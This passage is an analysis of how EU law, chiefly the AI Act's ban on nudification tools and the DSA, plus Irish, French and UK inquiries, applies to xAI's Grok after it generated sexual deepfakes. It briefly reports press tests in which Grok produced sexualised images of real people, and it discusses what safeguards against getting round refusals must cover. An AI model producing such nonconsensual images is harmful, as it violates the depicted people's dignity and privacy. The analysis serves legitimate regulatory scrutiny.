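Only the AI Office, part of the European Commission, can enforce the AI Act against AI systems that are built into a very large online platform or that run on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. Grok on X meets both conditions. The separate Grok app meets the second because xAI developed both the app and the model. The Commission can therefore act on the app under the AI Act without showing that it is part of X.

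The AI Office's procedure closely resembles the DSA's, from requests for information to preliminary findings and binding commitments. A national authority can ask the AI Office to look into a case, and the Office must say within four months whether it will act.

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) says a company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a group with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €1.4 billion. The DSA's maximum fine is slightly lower, at 6% of turnover.

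The 7% limit seems the better reading, because the article setting out the new rules for the AI Office refers to the higher tier of fines, which exists for banned practices. A company might still argue for a lower limit, since the same article lists breaches of "any applicable provision" under a lower tier, up to €15 million or 3%.

For small firms, the lower of the two amounts applies. A nudification site with a turnover of €1 million would therefore face a maximum fine of €70,000, which might not deter its owners much. The AI Office or a national authority could hurt such a business more by forcing it to withdraw the product.

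The DSA and the AI Act also overlap for AI inside a large platform. In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council describe the platform's risk assessment, mitigation measures and audits under the DSA as the "first point of entry" for assessing such AI. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act. But officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees, so the AI Office would need X's consent to use any internal documents about Grok that X has given the Commission in the DSA case.

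### Whether Grok would fall under the ban

The AI Act's ban does not apply to anything Grok did before 2 December 2026, so the Commission cannot use it to punish the launch of the photo editor. The ban can apply to Grok as it works now. The Act gives some older high-risk systems extra time to comply with other duties, but not with its bans.

Undressing people without their consent is not Grok's intended purpose, and X's rules prohibit deepfakes that do this. Grok's "spicy" mode is for explicit content, but that content can show fictional people.

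The case against Grok would therefore depend on the test for general tools. Sexual images of real people were certainly foreseeable by December 2026, after the events of January. The Reuters test showed that they were also reproducible without technical skill, at least early in the year. But the reporters did not ask for full nudity, so their results don't show how often Grok would have produced images within the ban. Gizmodo's test, in which Grok's website removed Musk's bikini, is closer to the legal definition but is only one example.

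According to the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. They must account for foreseeable attempts to get around them, and the company must correct misuse that it observes or others report. Examples in the recitals include training a model to refuse, filtering prompts and checking finished images. SpaceX's AI business says it already screens prompts and images.

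Grok as it worked in January would probably have failed this test. Three competing chatbots refused every one of the Reuters requests, which is good evidence of what was technically possible at the time. There is much less evidence about Grok in December. Virginia's investigators reported inconsistent results shortly before the ban took effect, but they did not test Grok in the EU. To decide whether Grok complies, the AI Office would need to run many new tests on the @grok account, the Grok tab and the separate app, in several EU languages.

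The law also leaves unclear how reliable a company's safeguards must be. They must "reliably prevent" the images, but the recitals accept safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood, and the law gives no number for either standard. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The final guidelines could clarify the standard.

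The ban could also make X's country-by-country safeguards insufficient. In January X promised to block some images only in countries where they were illegal. Providers now need adequate safeguards against nude deepfakes throughout the EU, whether or not requesting one is a crime in a particular country.

Since 2 December, providers of older image generators have also had a separate duty to mark AI-generated output in a form that software can read, as Jarovsky explains. This could help other platforms recognise a sexual deepfake when somebody uploads it, though it would not stop Grok from making one.

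### Irish, French and British inquiries

**Ireland.** The Data Protection Commission announced an inquiry into Grok's sexual images on 17 February 2026. The regulator enforces EU data protection law against X because X's European company is in Dublin. A photo of an identifiable person is personal data, so a company needs a legal basis to process it. The regulator is examining whether X had one, built privacy protection into the design, and carried out the data protection impact assessment that the law requires before risky processing.

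The inquiry can therefore establish whether X violated the rights of the people in the photos, a question the DSA case doesn't have to answer. Such a finding could help people who sue for compensation and could also lead to a fine of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. Canada's privacy commissioner reached a similar finding under Canadian law in June, but that does not bind the Irish regulator.

In November 2026, the Irish regulator asked X to stop training AI models on information about other people that an AI agent called Grok Bot had gathered. X confirmed that it had suspended this use, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026). This issue is separate from the sexual images, and the pause did not resolve the February inquiry.

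Coimisiún na Meán also opened an investigation of X under Ireland's Online Safety Code on 8 September 2026. It concerns possible failures in X's age checks, not the images Grok made (Molloy, 2026, *Investigation commenced into X under Online Safety Code*).

**France.** Criminal courts can convict individuals as well as companies. Paris prosecutors opened an investigation of X in January 2025 over suspected manipulation of its algorithms, and later extended it to Holocaust denial by Grok and to sexual deepfakes. The suspected offences include complicity in possessing and distributing CSAM. Investigators searched X's Paris offices on 3 February 2026, and prosecutors summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to voluntary interviews in April. Prosecutors had not charged anyone when they announced the search.

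A conviction in France would require proof that a particular person or company committed a crime, while the Commission needs to show only that X managed its risks badly. Neither an acquittal nor a conviction would by itself decide whether X breached the DSA, though the evidence behind a conviction could be very damaging to X.

**The United Kingdom.** Ofcom, the communications regulator, began investigating X in January 2026 under the Online Safety Act, the British counterpart to the DSA. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). This inquiry is the most similar to the Commission's. The British law requires a new risk assessment before a platform makes a "significant change" to its design, which looks like an easier test to meet than the DSA's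 "critical impact". Ofcom could therefore find that X should have assessed the photo editor even if the Commission finds that the DSA did not require it.

Ofcom's investigation of X over Grok seems to have still been open in the autumn. On 14 October, Ofcom (2026) published an update on X that covered Grok and X's first quarterly report on how it handles suspected hate and terrorist content. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), Ofcom said it still had concerns, although X had become faster at responding to reports of such content. Those concerns were about hate and terrorism, so they don't indicate what Ofcom will decide about Grok.

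### New rules or firmer enforcement

Supporters of a new ban could point to services outside the DSA's strictest duties. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* explains that the DSA can govern an AI tool inside a large platform, such as Grok on X, but is of little use against separate nudification apps. A teenager can use such an app to make a fake nude image of a classmate and send it to a few friends without ever using X.

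AlgorithmWatch points out in *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* that the DSA mainly addresses how sexual deepfakes spread on platforms. The organisation wants to ban AI that people can use to create them, including general software such as face-swapping apps. The final law is more lenient, because it allows general tools with adequate safeguards. This seems a sensible compromise, since almost any good image editor could produce a sexual deepfake if its developer did nothing to prevent it.

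A product ban also has the advantage of applying before anyone is harmed. A provider must have safeguards in place when it offers the tool, and authorities do not have to prove a systemic risk or count a platform's users.

The argument against a new ban is that the EU already had a law that covered the Grok scandal and used it too slowly. The DSA required X to assess and reduce Grok's risks, and in early January MEPs were urging the Commission to use it. Tech Policy Press argues that the DSA can fulfil its potential only if the investigation produces results. A new ban does not fix slow enforcement, particularly when the same institution is responsible for enforcing both laws against Grok.

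Early evidence offers some support for this view. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU after the ban took effect. It appeared on 3 December, only a day after the ban began, so it shows that the sites did not comply voluntarily, but not that enforcement had failed.

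The case for the ban is strongest for small websites and the separate Grok app, where the DSA gave the Commission little or no power to act. For Grok on X, the case for enforcing the DSA more firmly is stronger, because the Commission could have sought interim measures from 26 January, more than ten months before the ban took effect, and a DSA order could also have covered the bikini pictures.
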